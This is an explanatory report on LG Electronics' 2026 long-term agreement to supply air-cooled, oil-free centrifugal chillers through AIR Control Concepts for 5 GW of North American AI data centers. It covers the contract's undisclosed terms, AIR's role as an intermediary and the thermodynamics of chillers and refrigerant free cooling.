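# LG's agreement to supply chillers for 5 GW of AI data centers in North America

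## What did LG and AIR agree, and what does a chiller do?

On October 5, 2026, LG Electronics, the South Korean maker of appliances, televisions and air conditioners, announced a long-term agreement with AIR Control Concepts (AIR) to supply chillers for AI data centers in the United States and Canada. AIR is a group of heating, cooling, electrical and controls companies based in Norfolk, Virginia. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools water, which then carries heat away from a building or its equipment. AI data centers need a lot of cooling because the servers that train and run AI models give off heat around the clock. LG's chillers will serve projects totaling more than 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, according to Evertiq's *LG secures supply deal to boost AI data center cooling business* (2026).

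### The terms

LG Electronics USA, the company's North American subsidiary, signed a long-term supply agreement, which sets terms for several years or projects instead of requiring a bid for each project. The product is LG's air-cooled centrifugal chiller for AI data centers (Ko, 2026, *LG Electronics secures North American AI data center cooling deal*). An air-cooled chiller uses fans and coils to release heat to outdoor air, without a cooling tower. A centrifugal chiller's compressor squeezes refrigerant vapor with a fast-spinning wheel.

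The chiller also has a feature LG calls refrigerant free cooling. In cool weather, its refrigerant carries heat outdoors with less work from the compressor, which saves electricity. Ko writes the term as "refrigerant-free cooling", which would mean a machine with no refrigerant. The hyphen appears to be misplaced, since Evertiq writes "refrigerant free-cooling" for the same feature.

Korean coverage describes a slightly wider deal. According to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *LG전자, 북미서 5GW AIDC 냉각 설루션 장기 공급 계약 따냈다* (2026), LG will deliver "chillers and other cooling solutions" in stages. When LG announced the deal, the two companies were still discussing whether to add coolant distribution units (CDUs), the pumping units that liquid-cooled servers need. Chillers are the only product the coverage names as part of the signed deal, so the safest reading is that the agreement covers chillers, with CDUs as a possible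 addition.

The date of signing is less certain than the date of the announcement. *LG전자, 美 '에어 컨트롤 콘셉트'와 5GW AIDC 냉각솔루션 장기 공급계약* (류, 2026) dates the signing to October 5. *LG전자, 북미서 대형 AIDC 냉각 계약 체결* (고, 2026) says only that the subsidiary had signed "recently" and that LG announced it on the 5th. LG's press photograph of the signing is undated. English reports give the size as "more than 5 GW", while Korean reports give "a total of 5 GW", which may be rounded.

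LG did not disclose the price or the supply period, as 윤 (2026), in *[특징주] LG전자, AI 데이터센터 냉각 솔루션 공급계약 7%대↑*, noted the morning after the announcement. Press accounts of the announcement also give no number of machines, sites or minimum purchase, and they do not name the end customers. Evertiq calls them only "leading global data center operators", while 전 (2026), in *LG전자, 북미서 5GW 대형 AIDC 칠러 장기 공급계약*, describes them as very large global cloud companies.

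The most important gaps are the minimum purchase and the supply period. Unless the minimum is disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether AIR must buy chillers for 5 GW of projects or only has the option to. They also can't calculate the yearly volume without knowing the supply period, since 5 GW of projects would average about 1.7 GW a year over three years but 0.5 GW over ten.

### From the processor to the outdoor air

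A server turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. Energy is conserved, and a running server stores almost none of it and has practically no other way to release it.

Most of the conversion of electricity into heat happens inside the processors. A processor computes by switching billions of transistors on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance (a spot on the chip that holds electric charge). For a capacitance C at a supply voltage V, one full cycle of charging and discharging draws CV² of energy from the power supply. Half of it becomes heat in the circuit's resistance as the charge flows in, and the other half is stored in the capacitance until it becomes heat as the charge flows out. Transistors also leak some current while idle, which produces more heat. The bits that encode the result hold a negligible share of the energy.

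A little of the power leaves the server as signals in network cables. The fans use some to move air, but that energy also becomes heat as the air slows down. A server that draws 10 kW therefore gives off almost 10 kW of heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Without cooling, the server's processors would overheat and shut down, in some cases within seconds.

The heat can leave the server in air or in liquid. With air, a finned block of metal on the processor spreads the heat over a large surface, and the server's fans blow air through the fins. The hot air leaves the back of the server and goes to a computer room air handler (CRAH), a cabinet in which fans push the air across a coil of pipes full of cold water. The air gives up its heat to the water and returns to the servers. The range LG showed at an industry conference in April 2026 included CRAHs, according to ek-mag's *LG Electronics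 presented cooling solutions for AI data centers*.

Air, however, carries heat poorly. The coolant flow a processor needs is its power divided by the coolant's heat capacity per liter and by the coolant's temperature rise. If the coolant warms by 10°C, a 1 kW processor needs about 83 liters of air per second, or 24 milliliters of water, because water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat per liter. Fans can cool one such processor, but a rack with dozens of them, packed closely so that they can exchange data quickly, needs thousands of liters of air per second through a cabinet not much larger than a wardrobe. This is why, as 헤럴드경제 미주판 explained in its report on the deal, liquid cooling is spreading as operators install more high-performance graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

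The usual form of liquid cooling is direct-to-chip. A cold plate, a metal plate with fine channels inside, replaces the finned block on the processor, and liquid flows through the channels. LG's plate has skived fins, which are thin fins shaved from a solid piece of metal, to give the liquid more surface from which to absorb heat. The warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), where a heat exchanger passes the heat through thin metal walls into the building's water, and a pump sends the liquid back to the servers. The two liquids never mix, so dirt and scale from the building's pipes cannot clog the channels on the chips. According to ek-mag, LG's large CDU has a capacity of 1.4 megawatts (MW), enough for ten racks of 140 kW each. LG also makes a 600 kW model, which LG Electronics (2026) announced had passed the chip designer NVIDIA's tests in July 2026.

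Cold plates rarely capture all the heat. Memory, power supplies and network equipment often have no plate, and their heat goes into the room, so a liquid-cooled hall usually needs air handlers too. LG Electronics' *공기냉각부터 액체냉각까지 AI 데이터센터 열관리 솔루션 사업 본격 확대* (2025) describes the company's offer of combined air and liquid cooling, and its research on a third method, immersion, in which operators sink whole servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Digital Today reported that LG intends to supply chillers, room air handlers and liquid cooling together for a 20 MW AI data center planned in Wanju County, South Korea.

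Both routes transfer the heat to the building's water. Pumps send the warmed water through a closed circuit of pipes, called the chilled water loop, to the chillers, which in LG's case are outdoors. The chillers cool the water, and the pumps return it to the air handlers and CDUs to pick up more heat.

This last stage is difficult because heat flows unaided only from something warmer to something cooler. If the servers need water at 20°C and the outdoor air is 35°C, the air would warm the water. The chiller therefore moves heat from the water into a refrigerant, then compresses the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outdoor air. Heat can then flow from the refrigerant to the air, and fans carry it away from the coils. The electricity that runs the compressor also ends up as heat, so an air-cooled chiller releases more heat outdoors than it takes from the servers.

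LG's publicity makes this chain look simpler than it is. LG Electronics' *LG Strengthens Position in Commercial HVAC Market* (2024) defines chillers as "cooling systems that supply cool air to indoor spaces" by way of cold water and a heat exchanger. That describes a chiller and an air handler working together; the chiller alone produces only cold water. Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Signs HVAC MOU with GS ITM to Expand Data Center Supply* divides LG's range into CDUs that cool chips and chillers that cool rooms, but a liquid-cooled data center may still need a chiller. A CDU only moves heat from one liquid to another inside the building, so another machine has to move the heat outdoors. That machine may be a chiller or, if the servers can run on warm enough water, an outdoor coil with fans and no compressor.

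### What 5 GW measures

A watt is one joule of energy per second. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The industry measures data centers in watts because electricity, more than floor space, limits how much computing a site can hold. A data center's capacity is the most power it can draw or deliver to its equipment, and actual use is usually lower. If all the projects in LG's agreement ran at full capacity, 5 GW would come to 120 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day.

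The Wanju project is a substantial building at 20 MW, with a budget of 280 billion won through 2029, according to Digital Today. It would take 250 projects of that size to reach 5 GW.

The 5 GW in LG's announcement describes the data center projects, not the chillers' cooling capacity or the electricity they will use, though all three are measured in watts. If a hall's servers draw 10 MW, they give off very nearly 10 MW of heat. The hall therefore needs at least 10 MW of cooling capacity, or perhaps 12 MW with spare machines in case one fails. If chillers do all of that cooling and remove 5 kW of heat for each kilowatt of electricity (a coefficient of performance, or COP, of 5), they draw 2 MW.

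The 5 GW refers to the power capacity of the data centers, not to the chillers, though press reports blur the distinction. 윤 opened by describing cooling equipment "on a 5 GW scale", as if the figure measured the chillers, but a few lines later described LG as supplying chillers to data centers that total 5 GW. 류 reported that LG compared the 5 GW with a forecast by the research firm Omdia that the power capacity of the world's data centers will grow from 226 GW in 2026 to 334 GW in 2027, and called it about 5% of the increase. That comparison makes sense only if the 5 GW is also data center power.

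The 5% is nearly useless as a measure of LG's market share, though, because it compares the total capacity covered by a contract of undisclosed length with a single year of growth. If AIR's projects were spread evenly over five years, each year's 1 GW would be less than 1% of the growth that Omdia forecasts for 2027.

LG has also not said publicly whether the 5 GW covers the computing equipment alone or the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Developers may quote either figure. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, sites that draw 5 GW in total have 4 GW of computing equipment, while 5 GW of computing equipment would need 6.25 GW in total. The cooling systems would have to remove a quarter more heat from the servers in the second case.

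LG's chillers could provide more or less than 5 GW of cooling for the 5 GW of projects. Evertiq describes the chillers as "supporting" projects of that size, which would still be accurate if AIR bought some of a site's chillers from another maker, or if some of the heat left through outdoor coils that need no chiller. Spare chillers would raise the total. LG has not published the cooling capacity it expects to ship.

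## Who is AIR, and what does a long-term supply agreement commit it to?

AIR sells, installs and services other companies' equipment for building owners, so LG's customer under the agreement is an intermediary. LG's chiller sales through AIR will depend on how much AIR has promised to buy, which neither company has disclosed, and on whether the data center owners AIR serves accept LG's machines.

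### A group of local companies

AIR was formerly called Hobbs & Associates, a name one of its companies still uses. When the investment firm Blackstone first bought a stake in AIR, it described AIR as a company that supports makers of commercial heating and cooling equipment, and named 14 local companies in the group (Blackstone, 2024). In January 2026, AIR had more than 38 companies and 1,900 employees. On its website, however, AIR Control Concepts lists more than 45 companies, 2,500 employees and 125 offices across 35 US states and Canada.

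Acquisitions account for much of this growth. AIR Control Concepts' *News & Insights* page lists companies in Florida, Quebec and New York among those that joined in 2026. AIR has also started to expand into Europe. The local companies keep their names and customers, while AIR provides shared services such as finance, training and IT.

Many companies of this kind are manufacturers' representatives. A representative sells equipment from several makers in one territory, employs engineers who help customers choose it, and often stocks parts and sends out technicians. Air Equipment Company, for example, represents more than 45 manufacturers, including LG and two other chiller makers, York and Multistack. Havtech (2025) sells data centers equipment from Daikin Applied, which also makes chillers. Air Equipment Company's list shows that a representative can sell LG's chillers alongside a competitor's,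 but neither firm is among the 14 that Blackstone named, so their lists are not evidence of what AIR's companies sell.

Some of AIR's companies probably sell chillers made by LG's rivals. AIR has more than 45 local companies, and many had their own suppliers before they joined. Blackstone wrote in 2024 that AIR supported "numerous" equipment makers, but did not name them. Press reports on the LG agreement don't say that AIR must buy only from LG, or that LG must sell only through AIR.

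AIR serves data centers through a unit called AIR Mission Critical. "Mission critical" is the building trade's term for sites that must run without interruption, such as data centers and hospitals. 헤럴드경제 미주판 describes the unit as a specialist subsidiary through which AIR carries out large projects, but names none of them. In a staff announcement, AIR Control Concepts listed the unit as one of several "teams" that its new parts manager would support. The unit is probably meant to give large customers one point of contact. Otherwise, a cloud company building in Virginia, Texas and Ohio would have to deal with a different representative in each state.

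### From specification to service

A chiller reaches a data center in four steps, and a company like AIR can have a part in each.

The data center's owner hires a consulting engineer, who calculates how much heat the building must get rid of and writes a specification for the chillers, covering cooling capacity, water temperatures, electricity use, noise and dimensions. The engineer often designs around one maker's machine and lists acceptable alternatives. Representatives do much of their selling at this stage by running calculations for the engineer, hoping the design will suit a machine they sell. The owner makes the final choice, and owners with many similar sites often approve a short list of machines for all of them.

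The mechanical contractor buys the chillers for an ordinary building, but data center owners often order them directly, because chillers can take many months to arrive and an owner may not want to wait until it has hired a contractor. The representative can take a commission on a sale between the maker and the buyer, or it can buy the machines itself and resell them at a higher price.

LG and AIR haven't said publicly whether AIR will resell the chillers or sell them on commission. If AIR works on commission, the data center owners are LG's buyers, and AIR has no purchases of its own to guarantee. A "supply agreement" with AIR more naturally suggests resale, because in a commission arrangement LG would normally sign supply contracts with the owners and a separate sales agency contract with AIR.

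To install the chillers, the mechanical contractor lifts them into place and connects the pipes, and an electrical contractor connects the power. Technicians from the maker or the representative then start the machines, and a separate specialist tests the whole system. Some of AIR's companies do contracting work. Cardinal Control Systems, which AIR bought in May 2026, installs heating and cooling controls in New York as a contractor, according to AIR Control Concepts' *AIR Expands Controls Capabilities with Strategic Acquisition of Cardinal Control Systems* (2026). AIR also holds contracts to supply labor and materials to public agencies. Neither example shows that AIR installs chillers in data centers.

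After the handover, someone has to maintain the chillers, keep spare parts nearby and respond when a machine fails. The evidence for AIR's role is strongest in servicing, since the group has more than 450 heating and cooling technicians. On October 8, 2026, three days after LG announced the agreement, AIR Control Concepts (2026) named John Eisenhart president of "aftermarket solutions", the trade's term for parts and service after the sale.

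Korean press reports give AIR a larger role than this. According to 전, AIR oversees data centers from design and construction through procurement to aftermarket service. AIR's own publicity mostly describes a network of equipment sellers, controls specialists and service firms. The two accounts are compatible if "design" refers to cooling systems, but they conflict if it means that AIR designs and builds whole data centers. AIR's account is the better guide to what it does.

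LG has good reason to want such a partner. Mark Ardire, its chiller sales director, told the trade publication ACHR News that LG's chillers were only beginning to go into American buildings in early 2026, a year after LG introduced them in the US. He also said that a modern data center can need "dozens or hundreds" of chillers. An owner who buys that many from a newcomer will want to know who will repair them, and LG could not quickly build a network comparable to AIR's 125 offices on its own.

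### Blackstone's ownership

Blackstone first invested in AIR in July 2024, joining AIR's managers and Madison Dearborn Partners, a Chicago private equity firm that already held a stake. On January 7, 2026, Blackstone (2026) announced that it had bought out Madison Dearborn and become AIR's "sole institutional investor". Blackstone is not the only owner, however. Brad Hobbs, AIR's founder and chief executive, was to invest alongside it with his family, and AIR's managers and employees had kept what Blackstone called a "meaningful" share in 2024. The parties did not disclose the terms of either deal.

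Blackstone also invests in data centers. Its funds bought QTS, a large American data center operator, in 2021. Having a shared investor doesn't show that QTS buys cooling equipment from AIR or will receive any of LG's chillers. Blackstone named no data center customer in its two announcements about AIR, and neither did the press in its reports on the LG agreement.

Blackstone manages more than $1.2 trillion, but as a shareholder it is not normally liable for AIR's debts. If AIR has agreed to buy a minimum number of chillers, LG can claim payment only from AIR unless Blackstone or someone else has signed a guarantee.

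### Four forms of supply agreement

A long-term supply agreement can firmly commit the buyer to purchases, or do little more than set prices for years. Korean reports call LG's agreement a *bon-gyeyak* (본계약), a definitive contract rather than a preliminary understanding. The term indicates that the contract is binding, but not how many chillers AIR must buy. Such agreements usually take one of four forms, or combine them.

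In a **fixed-volume** agreement, the buyer commits to buying a stated number of machines by set dates. LG could plan its production and count on the revenue. AIR would carry the risk that its customers delay or cancel their data centers, and would expect a lower price in return.

Under a **minimum purchase** commitment, AIR could buy fewer chillers than it forecast, but would pay a penalty if it bought fewer than an agreed minimum. The strictest version is "take or pay", in which the buyer pays the full price of the minimum whether or not it takes the machines. A weak penalty protects the seller much less. If LG expected a profit of 20% of the price of each chiller, and AIR owed 10% of the price for each one it failed to buy, LG would lose half its expected profit on those chillers.

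With **reserved capacity**, AIR would pay LG a fee or deposit to hold factory slots. AIR would be paying mainly for delivery dates, which can matter more than price when a late chiller delays a data center's opening. LG will also have new slots to offer at its first US chiller factory, in Virginia, which is due to start production in the first half of 2027, according to Climate Control News' *LG expands chiller production* (2026). Evertiq reported that Hayden Bland, AIR's president, said data center operators want "capacity and certainty" and that AIR and LG were building "manufacturing capacity" together. His remarks would fit a reservation, but also a general hope that LG will expand.

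A **preferred-supplier** agreement with no minimum purchase fixes prices, specifications and warranty terms in advance. AIR would place a separate order for each project and owe LG nothing until it ordered. LG would gain a favored position and AIR would save time on each purchase, but neither could count on a particular volume.

The difference shows when demand is higher or lower than planned. As an invented example, suppose LG and AIR planned for 500 MW of chillers in a year.

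| Form of agreement | AIR's customers need only 300 MW | AIR's customers need 700 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed volume of 500 MW | AIR pays for 500 MW and must store or resell 200 MW | LG owes 500 MW; the rest needs a new deal |
| Minimum purchase of 400 MW | AIR pays a penalty on 100 MW | LG owes whatever maximum the contract sets |
| Reserved capacity of 500 MW | AIR loses its fee or deposit on 200 MW | LG owes 500 MW on time; AIR may have to wait for the rest |
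| Preferred supplier, no minimum | AIR owes nothing extra | LG owes only the orders it has accepted |

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every US state has adopted for sales of goods, courts generally won't enforce a sales contract beyond the quantity stated in writing. That quantity can be a number or the buyer's "requirements", meaning however much the buyer turns out to need.

A supply agreement that states no quantity may not bind either side to future orders. In *MSSC v. Airboss* (2023), the Michigan Supreme Court considered a car-parts supplier that was losing money under a "blanket" purchase order with no stated quantity. The court held that the word "blanket" did not state a quantity, so the supplier did not have to accept future orders at the old price. If similar law governs LG's agreement and the contract has no quantity term, LG would not have to supply chillers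 for 5 GW of data centers, and AIR would not have to buy them.

### Does the agreement spare LG from bidding?

Ko paraphrased LG as saying that the partnership "goes beyond individual project bids". An LG official went further, telling 헤럴드경제 미주판 that the agreement secures stable revenue.

The claim about bidding is probably half right. LG competes first when AIR chooses a supplier, and again when a data center owner chooses between AIR's offer and someone else's. A long-term agreement can settle the first competition for years, but not the second unless the owner has already agreed to buy through AIR. If a cloud company asks both AIR and a Daikin representative to price 100 chillers, LG still has to compete for the order, even though AIR submits the bid.

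Part of the second contest seems to be over. The same official said that LG had met the demanding technical and reliability standards of very large data center projects. Owners take time to approve a new chiller and have little reason to repeat the work for another maker, so approval would give LG an advantage in later orders. The 5 GW figure also suggests that AIR has a list of projects in mind. But Evertiq quotes Hobbs as saying that the agreement would support "our customers' growth for years to come", so the list may include data centers that nobody has ordered yet.

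The claim about stable revenue has less support. It would be true if AIR had committed to a fixed volume or a substantial minimum purchase, but LG has announced neither. A fixed commitment for the full 5 GW seems least likely, because AIR would bear the risk of construction delays at data centers it does not own. LG's plan to deliver in stages fits an arrangement in which AIR orders chillers as each project goes ahead. The agreement most plausibly makes LG a preferred supplier, perhaps with reserved factory capacity or a modest minimum purchase. In that case, LG's revenue would still rise and fall with AIR's projects.

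## How does LG's air-cooled chiller work?

LG launched the chiller it will supply to AIR on September 20, 2026, fifteen days before it announced the agreement. The machine is air-cooled and has an oil-free, variable-speed centrifugal compressor, according to IT之家's *LG推出AI数据中心专用涡轮冷水机，号称可降低30%耗电量* (2026). LG probably already had a chiller of this kind, since LG (2025) listed an air-cooled, oil-free centrifugal chiller among its products for a Washington trade show seventeen months earlier.

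The compressor uses most of a chiller's electricity. An efficient chiller therefore needs a compressor that wastes little power and a way to slow it down or switch it off when the weather allows.

### Around the refrigerant circuit

A refrigerant is a fluid that boils at a low temperature, and its boiling point rises with pressure. LG's chiller uses R-513A, which boils at about −29°C at atmospheric pressure (roughly 1 bar), 15°C at about 5 bar, and 45°C at about 12 bar. A chiller keeps the refrigerant at low pressure where it should boil and absorb heat, and at high pressure where it should condense and release heat.

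Suppose the servers need water at 20°C on a day when the outdoor air is 35°C. The water comes back from the building at 30°C and enters the evaporator, typically a steel cylinder with water pipes running through it. Refrigerant surrounds the pipes at 15°C and 5 bar, and heat from the warmer water makes it boil. The refrigerant absorbs a lot of heat as it boils but stays at 15°C, and the water leaves at 20°C. To remove 1 MW of heat, the evaporator has to boil about 6 kg of refrigerant a second.

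The compressor draws in this vapor and squeezes it to about 12 bar, which also heats it to around 50 or 55°C.

The hot vapor then flows to the condenser, a bank of finned tubes through which fans pull outdoor air. The vapor loses heat to the air, cools to 45°C (its boiling point at 12 bar), and condenses at that temperature. The condenser has to release the 1 MW that came from the water plus the energy the compressor added, or about 1.2 MW in all.

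Finally, the liquid passes through the expansion valve, a narrow adjustable opening, and its pressure drops back to 5 bar. R-513A can't stay liquid at 45°C at that pressure, so about a quarter of it turns to vapor at once. This evaporation absorbs heat from the remaining liquid, cooling the whole mixture to 15°C. The mixture then flows back into the evaporator.

The low pressure in this circuit depends mostly on the temperature of the servers' water, and the high pressure depends mostly on the weather. The difference between the evaporating and condensing temperatures, called the "lift", is 30°C in this example and shrinks as the weather cools.

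### A compressor without oil

A centrifugal compressor contains a bladed wheel called an impeller. Vapor enters near the center, and the spinning blades fling it outward at high speed. It then flows into a widening passage, where it slows and its pressure rises. LG's oil-free centrifugal chillers use two-stage compressors, in which two impellers compress the vapor one after the other.

The shaft spins so fast that ordinary bearings would need oil. In a chiller, some of that oil escapes into the refrigerant and coats the heat exchangers, where it acts as insulation. LG uses magnetic bearings instead. In normal running, electromagnets hold the shaft in midair while sensors track its position and a controller adjusts the magnets' current to keep it centered. As IT之家 explained, magnetic bearings remove the mechanical friction, the oil pump and its pipes, and the film of oil in the heat exchangers.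 The magnets use some electricity, though normally less than oiled bearings lose to friction.

In December 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Holds Meeting with Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy* described LG as the only company to use oil-free magnetic bearings in large air-cooled chillers. That may depend on what counts as "large", since Mitsubishi Electric sells an air-cooled chiller with oil-free centrifugal compressors that removes up to 1,558 kW of heat.

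The variable-speed drive, or inverter, controls the wheel's speed by changing the frequency of the motor's electricity supply. When the outdoor air falls from 35°C to 15°C, the refrigerant can condense at about 25°C and 7 bar instead of 45°C and 12 bar. Compressing each kilogram of vapor then takes about a third as much work. The work a wheel does on each kilogram grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the wheel could in principle turn at a little under 60% of its hot-weather speed. A fixed-speed compressor would waste part of the energy that slowing the wheel could save.

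The compressor can slow down only so far. If its wheel turns too slowly for the pressure ahead of it, vapor rushes backward through the compressor. This fault, called surge, can damage the machine. LG's *What is R-1233zd Oil-free Inverter Chiller* describes controls that detect and prevent surge in another of its chiller lines.

LG also advertises a 51% gain in part-load efficiency over fixed-speed models. It based the figure on a 500-ton oil-free chiller running at a quarter of its capacity. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW, so that machine can remove roughly 1.8 MW of heat. AI servers work around the clock, so a data center's chillers usually run well above a quarter of their capacity, and the gain there is likely to be smaller.

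Restart time matters more in a data center than in an office because servers can keep running on batteries after a power cut, heating the water while the chillers restart. LG's chiller returns to full cooling capacity within 180 seconds of the power coming back, according to IT之家. In 180 seconds, 1 MW of servers releases 180 megajoules of heat, enough to warm 4,300 liters of water by 10°C if the chiller removes none of it. A tank of cold water can provide cooling until the chiller recovers. LG showed one in September 2026 as part of a prefabricated container of pumps and valves, according to *LG전자, '모듈형 냉각' 앞세워 AI 데이터센터 시장 공략* (황, 2026).

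### Capacity, refrigerant and efficiency

LG's *Data Center Solutions* page gives a capacity range of 200 to 5,000 tons, or about 0.7 to 17.6 MW, for its chillers as a group. Neither that page nor IT之家's launch report gives the capacity or efficiency of the air-cooled centrifugal model. The upper end of the range is a poor guide to this model because very large chillers are usually water-cooled and release heat through a cooling tower.

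Mitsubishi Electric's chiller, which also uses R-513A, is a better guide to the likely size of LG's. It comes in sizes from 300 to 1,558 kW and supplies water at 5 to 20°C, though LG's could be larger or smaller.

IT之家 reported that the chiller's refrigerant, R-513A, has a global warming potential (GWP) more than 50% lower than that of the older refrigerant R-134a. Mitsubishi Electric lists R-513A's GWP as 573, which means that a leaked kilogram would cause 573 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, usually measured over 100 years. R-134a's GWP is about 1,300 on the same scale, so the reduction is about 56%.

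### Why cold weather saves so much electricity

Physics sets an upper limit on a chiller's COP, the heat it removes divided by the electricity it uses:

COP limit = T_cold ÷ (T_hot − T_cold)

T_cold is the temperature at which the refrigerant evaporates, and T_hot is the temperature at which it condenses. Both are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273).

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy can't fall. When heat flows at a steady temperature, the entropy it carries is the heat divided by that temperature. If the refrigerant absorbs heat Q and the compressor adds work W, the condenser must release Q + W. The refrigerant must release at least as much entropy as it absorbed, so (Q + W) ÷ T_hot must be at least Q ÷ T_cold. Rearranging gives the smallest possible W, and dividing Q by that W gives the formula.

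On the hot day, the refrigerant evaporates at 15°C and condenses at 45°C, so the limit is 288 ÷ 30, or 9.6. When the outdoor air is 15°C and the refrigerant condenses at 25°C, the limit is 288 ÷ 10, or 28.8. The 20°C drop in condensing temperature cuts the lift to a third, which triples the limit.

Real compressors lose energy to turbulence, leakage and electrical resistance. If a machine reaches half the limit, its COP is 4.8 on a 35°C day and 14.4 on a 15°C day. To remove 1 MW of heat, its compressor draws 208 kW on the hot day and 69 kW on the cool one.

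The fans and controls also need power. IT之家 reported that the compressor uses more than 80% of total electricity, presumably the chiller's total. If it uses exactly 80% on the hot day, everything else draws 52 kW and the whole chiller draws 260 kW. If everything else still draws 52 kW on the cool day, the chiller draws 121 kW. When the compressor can stop altogether, the chiller draws only 52 kW, or less if the fans can slow down.

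Warmer water helps in the same way. If the servers can use water at 25°C instead of 20°C, the refrigerant can evaporate at 20°C. The hot-day limit rises from 9.6 to 11.7, and the compressor needs about 18% less electricity.

The assumption that a machine always reaches half the limit is generous in cool weather, because some losses don't shrink with the lift. Compressors may also need changes before they can run steadily at low lift. Danfoss, a Danish compressor maker, says its engineers and those of the chiller maker Smardt had to alter both the software and the compressors to achieve this in a trial at a data center of the Australian operator NEXTDC.

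### When can the compressor stop?

Free cooling uses cold outdoor air for some or all of the cooling, so the compressor works less or stops. The fans still use power, and some designs also need power for extra pumping.

Heat exchangers need a temperature difference to work. The gap that must remain between the outdoor air and the water is the approach temperature, and it gives the threshold for stopping the compressor:

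highest usable outdoor temperature = water temperature − approach temperature

With water at 20°C and a coil with an approach of 8°C, outdoor air can do all the cooling when it is 12°C or colder. A larger coil with an approach of 5°C would raise that threshold to 15°C, while a cheaper one with an approach of 12°C would lower it to 8°C.

The water temperature matters even more, because operators can vary it much more widely. Fraunhofer FFB, a German research center for battery production, gives 6°C as the standard cooling temperature of magnetic-bearing chillers. At that temperature, with an approach of 8°C, free cooling could do all the work only when the outdoor air is below −2°C. The threshold would be 22°C with 30°C water, and 37°C with the 45°C water that some liquid-cooled servers accept.

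How often the air is cold enough depends on the climate. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, averages about 13°C over the year, so a threshold of 12°C would allow full free cooling roughly half the time. In Phoenix, Arizona, the air would be that cold mainly on winter nights and mornings.

Dirt on the evaporator tubes lowers the outdoor temperature at which the chiller can stop its compressor. LG's *Chiller Annual Maintenance* page advises owners to track the difference between the temperature of the water leaving the evaporator and that of the refrigerant inside it, and to use this difference to decide when to clean the tubes. If deposits widen it by 2°C, a machine that could stop its compressor at 12°C outdoors would have to wait until the temperature fell to 10°C.

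Outdoor air can also do part of the cooling above the threshold. For example, if water returns from the servers at 30°C and must be cooled to 20°C, a coil with an approach of 8°C can bring it down to 25°C when the outdoor air is at 17°C. The compressor does the other half of the cooling. This is an advantage of waterside free cooling, in which outdoor air cools the water, or a mixture of water and antifreeze, through a separate coil. Mitsubishi Electric's chiller works this way, with outdoor air taking over more of the load until the compressors are no longer needed.

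Data centers can also blow filtered outdoor air into the server hall. Trane Technologies (2026), an American maker of chillers, notes that this helps only equipment cooled by air, and that bringing in so much air makes it harder to keep dust out. For a hall full of liquid-cooled AI servers, the choice is mostly between cooling the water through its own coil and using the refrigerant to carry the heat outdoors.

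### How LG moves refrigerant with the compressor off

In LG's refrigerant-based free cooling, the refrigerant still boils in the evaporator and condenses in the outdoor coil, but the compressor doesn't have to push it from one to the other.

According to IT之家's launch report, which has the best description, the compressor stops in winter, and refrigerant condensed by the cold circulates "by itself" (自行循环) and carries the heat away. The report places the cold indoors, which must be a mistake, because the refrigerant can condense only where the air is colder than it is. 권 (2026), in *류재철 LG전자 사장 "AI 데이터센터 경쟁력, 냉각 기술이 좌우*, wrote that LG runs the compressor as little as possible and circulates the refrigerant, but did not explain how.

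In a thermosiphon, refrigerant circulates without a pump. At 5°C outdoors, vapor in the condenser turns to liquid, which lowers the pressure there and draws in vapor from the warmer evaporator. The liquid is much denser than the vapor, so gravity pulls it back down to the evaporator if the condenser is higher. The difference in temperature between the servers' water and the outdoor air drives the loop.

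Gravity provides little pressure, however. A one-meter column of liquid R-513A produces only about 0.12 bar, while the compressor adds about 7 bar on the hot day. The pipes and valves therefore have to be wide, and the vapor needs an easy path around or through the idle compressor. The absence of oil helps because slow-moving refrigerant in an oiled machine can leave oil in the coils instead of carrying it back to the bearings.

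Some makers add a small pump so that the design doesn't have to rely on height. Neither IT之家 nor 권 mentions a pump in LG's chiller, and "by itself" would be an odd description of a pumped circuit. LG's chiller most likely uses natural circulation, but only a diagram from LG could confirm this.

The phrase "refrigerant-free cooling" in Ko's report is a misprint that wrongly suggests the chiller works without refrigerant. In free cooling, the refrigerant carries all the heat from the water to the outdoor coil. 권's Korean term, 냉매 기반 프리쿨링, unambiguously means "refrigerant-based free cooling." ACHR News' *Comprehensive thermal and power solutions from LG aim to meet critical energy* uses the same wording in English for one of LG's smaller chillers.

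LG's earlier publicity may have added to the confusion. LG (2025) described free cooling in its air-cooled chillers as running "without the refrigerant cycle". That could mean the compressor was off, or that those machines cooled the water through a separate coil. The chillers did contain refrigerant, since the same sentence describes a mechanical cooling mode that uses it.

### Refrigerant or water?

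The two kinds of free cooling differ mainly in what travels to the outdoor coil.

| Part | Waterside free cooling | Refrigerant free cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Coils | A water coil in addition to the condenser | The condenser does both jobs |
| Pumps | Pumps push water through the extra coil, or run a separate loop | None for a thermosiphon |
| Antifreeze | Usually needed where winters are freezing | Not needed in the outdoor coil |
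| Fans | Often pull air through two coils | Pull air through one coil |
| Mild weather | The water coil can do part of the job | Needs a mixed mode, such as separate refrigerant circuits |

In many waterside designs, the water coil sits in front of the condenser, so the fans have to pull air through both, even in summer when the water coil is idle. Placing the coils side by side avoids this but takes up more space.

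Free cooling with refrigerant also takes less pumping than waterside free cooling. Moving 1 MW of heat takes about 24 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C, but only about 6 kg of refrigerant a second, because the refrigerant absorbs the heat by boiling. Gravity can return the refrigerant once it condenses. Both designs need pumps to send water to the building, so the only extra pumping in waterside free cooling is what it takes to overcome the resistance of the water coil.

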